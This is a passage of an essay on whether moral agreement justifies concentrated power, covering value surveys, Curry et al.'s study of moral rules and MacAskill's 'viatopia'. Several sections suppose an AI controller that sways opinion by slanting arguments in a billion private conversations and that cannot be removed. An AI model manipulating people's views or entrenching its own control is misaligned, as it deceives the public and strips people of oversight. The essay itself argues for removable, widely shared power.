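Trade can advance the correct moral view only if someone who holds it has something to trade. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach that view after reflection. A single ruler chosen at random would have a 0.1% chance of being one of them. A council of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and an assembly of 10,000 would almost certainly include several. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a world dictator would probably discover the right values and act on them. If those readers are wrong, the importance of getting values right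 is a reason to spread power widely. A common authority might still be needed to enforce bargains and prevent threats, though MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would accept one.

### What do people agree on now?

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether some moral rules are universal. They predicted that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies and found 962 cases of moral approval or disapproval of one of these behaviours.

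Of the 962 passages, 961 expressed approval. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a person for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of others. But seven other passages about the Chuuk showed respect for property.

The result is impressive, but the records mentioned only 4.4 of the seven rules in the average society, so they don't show that every society held all seven. Two of the three people who classified the passages also wrote the study, and at first the third often disagreed with them about fairness. The rules are also very general. A slave-owner could be brave, loyal to his family and scrupulous about other people's property while treating human beings as property. People can therefore share all seven rules and still disagree about whom they protect.

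On more specific values, countries have often grown further apart. The World Values Survey asked 40 of the same questions in every round between 1981 and 2022. Across the 76 countries that took part at least twice, with about 406,000 respondents, national averages diverged on 27 of the 40. The gaps grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience, mainly because rich Western countries moved away from the rest. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. However, countries in the same region became more alike, and most of the global divergence happened in the earlier rounds.

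The table compares early and recent answers in two pairs of places. Higher scores out of 1 mean more acceptance.

| Question | Early answers | Recent answers | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in children? | Australia 39%, Pakistan 32% | Australia 18%, Pakistan 49% | 7 to 31 points |
| Is divorce justifiable? | Australia 0.45, Pakistan 0.10 | Australia 0.74, Pakistan 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
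| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Canada 0.49, Hong Kong 0.29 | Canada 0.74, Hong Kong 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions on obedience. But Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, and the gap between them grew because Canada changed faster. If Hong Kong kept changing after Canada stopped, the gap would close. So the survey is good evidence that trade and television have not yet made the world's values alike, but it cannot show where those values will end up.

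### Protections and ways of life

Agreement on basic protections, such as bans on slavery and torture, reduces diversity much less than agreement on how to live. Two societies that both forbid slavery can still differ about religion, marriage, work and what children owe their parents. If everyone agreed about those things as well, societies would have no reason to remain different. But people could also agree that variety is good, and that agreement would support different ways of living.

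It is often hard to tell whether a dispute is about a way of life or about basic protections. Defenders of slavery in the American South called it a domestic institution and told outsiders to leave their way of life alone. Today people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought. If chickens matter morally as much as some people think, this is an atrocity, and a ban would be a basic protection. If they matter very little, a ban would destroy part of most of the world's cuisines for a small gain. A controller could not settle this by promising to enforce only basic protections, because it would first have to decide who deserves them. Chickens also cannot revolt, so they depend on others to judge correctly how much they matter.

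### Agreement that nobody can check

Mill wanted critics of Mormon polygamy to send missionaries. The United States government used the law instead, and in 1890, after years of pressure, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They are sincere, and many could give good reasons, but their sincerity doesn't show whether argument or pressure changed their church's position.

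A controller could shape opinion much more gently. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill pointed out that millions of people already ask AI systems for political information and advice on how to act, and that a handful of people in AI companies decide how those systems respond. He would like AI to help people reflect on their own values without promoting a particular moral view. A controller that ignored this advice could sway people without banning any books, by making one side's arguments slightly clearer in a billion private conversations.

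If a controller could produce moral agreement, that agreement would be much weaker evidence of truth. Suppose a moral claim is as likely to be true as false, and people who reason freely have a 60% chance of coming to agree on it if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. When they do agree, the claim is about 86% likely to be true (0.6/0.7). If a controller would have produced the agreement whether or not the claim was true, the probability stays at 50%. Someone who thought free reasoning and a controller equally likely before seeing the agreement should end up at about 59%.

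A controller might spread only claims it had good reason to believe. The agreement would then be as reliable as the controller, but people could know that only if they already trusted the controller. Parfit thought disagreement should make people doubt themselves. A controller that made everyone agree would remove this reason for doubt, even if people were just as likely to be wrong.

People living under the controller could test a moral agreement by having groups from different traditions consult AI advisers built by separate teams, while other groups used no AI advice. If all the groups still reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be much better evidence for it. But the test would show little if the controller chose the groups, trained the advisers and reported the results. An honest controller would therefore have a reason to want some communities that it did not advise or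 control, because it could not prove its honesty without them.

### Keeping options open

MacAskill has since proposed that humanity should wait to choose a final destination. In Forethought's January 2026 essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he recommends aiming for *viatopia*, his name for a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to become nearly as good as possible. A society can prepare itself to find a good future without knowing what that future looks like, just as a teenager can get a good education without knowing what career she wants.

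He contrasts this with designing a utopia, which has gone badly in the past, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. By his formal definition, a society is a viatopia if the expected value of its future is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60% chance of reaching that best future and a 40% chance of a worthless one would qualify.

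MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society needs includes very little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, many possible futures kept open, and debates in which better arguments win over time. It also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This definition allows for a single careful controller, which could in principle provide all of these things and might be better than two hundred governments at preventing war.

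MacAskill nevertheless favours spreading power widely. He told Wiblin that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection. He added that people who win supreme power are often unusually cruel, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao, and that people reflect better among others who can push back. The concern about cruelty doesn't apply to a benevolent AI. The one about pushback applies only partly, since an AI could arrange debates between copies of itself, though they might all share its blind spots. The concern about wrong moral views applies fully to a controller that acts on its own idea of the good, and much less to one that leaves the large decisions to others.

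He would prefer a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together, because any one of them might become authoritarian, but they probably wouldn't all do so. This would divide control among several governments, but the coalition would still be a singleton if its AI could overrule everyone else. So viatopia seems to require that many people have enough power to refuse a bad plan. That is compatible with a single authority if those people share control of it.

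It is much harder to reconcile with a controller that nobody can remove. Even a careful one would close off every future without it, including some that people might prefer after more thought. The controller would have to be removable to keep those futures open, but one that is easy to remove provides less of the stability on MacAskill's list.

MacAskill values keeping options open mainly as a way to find a near-best future, so people might give those options up once they thought they had found it. A reader who commented on the essay asked whether society should instead stay open to change forever, in case a grand vision that seemed excellent turned out to be a narrow mistake. Berlin's view that genuine goods cannot all fit together gives another reason to stay open, because even people who had made no mistake could want more than one kind of society.
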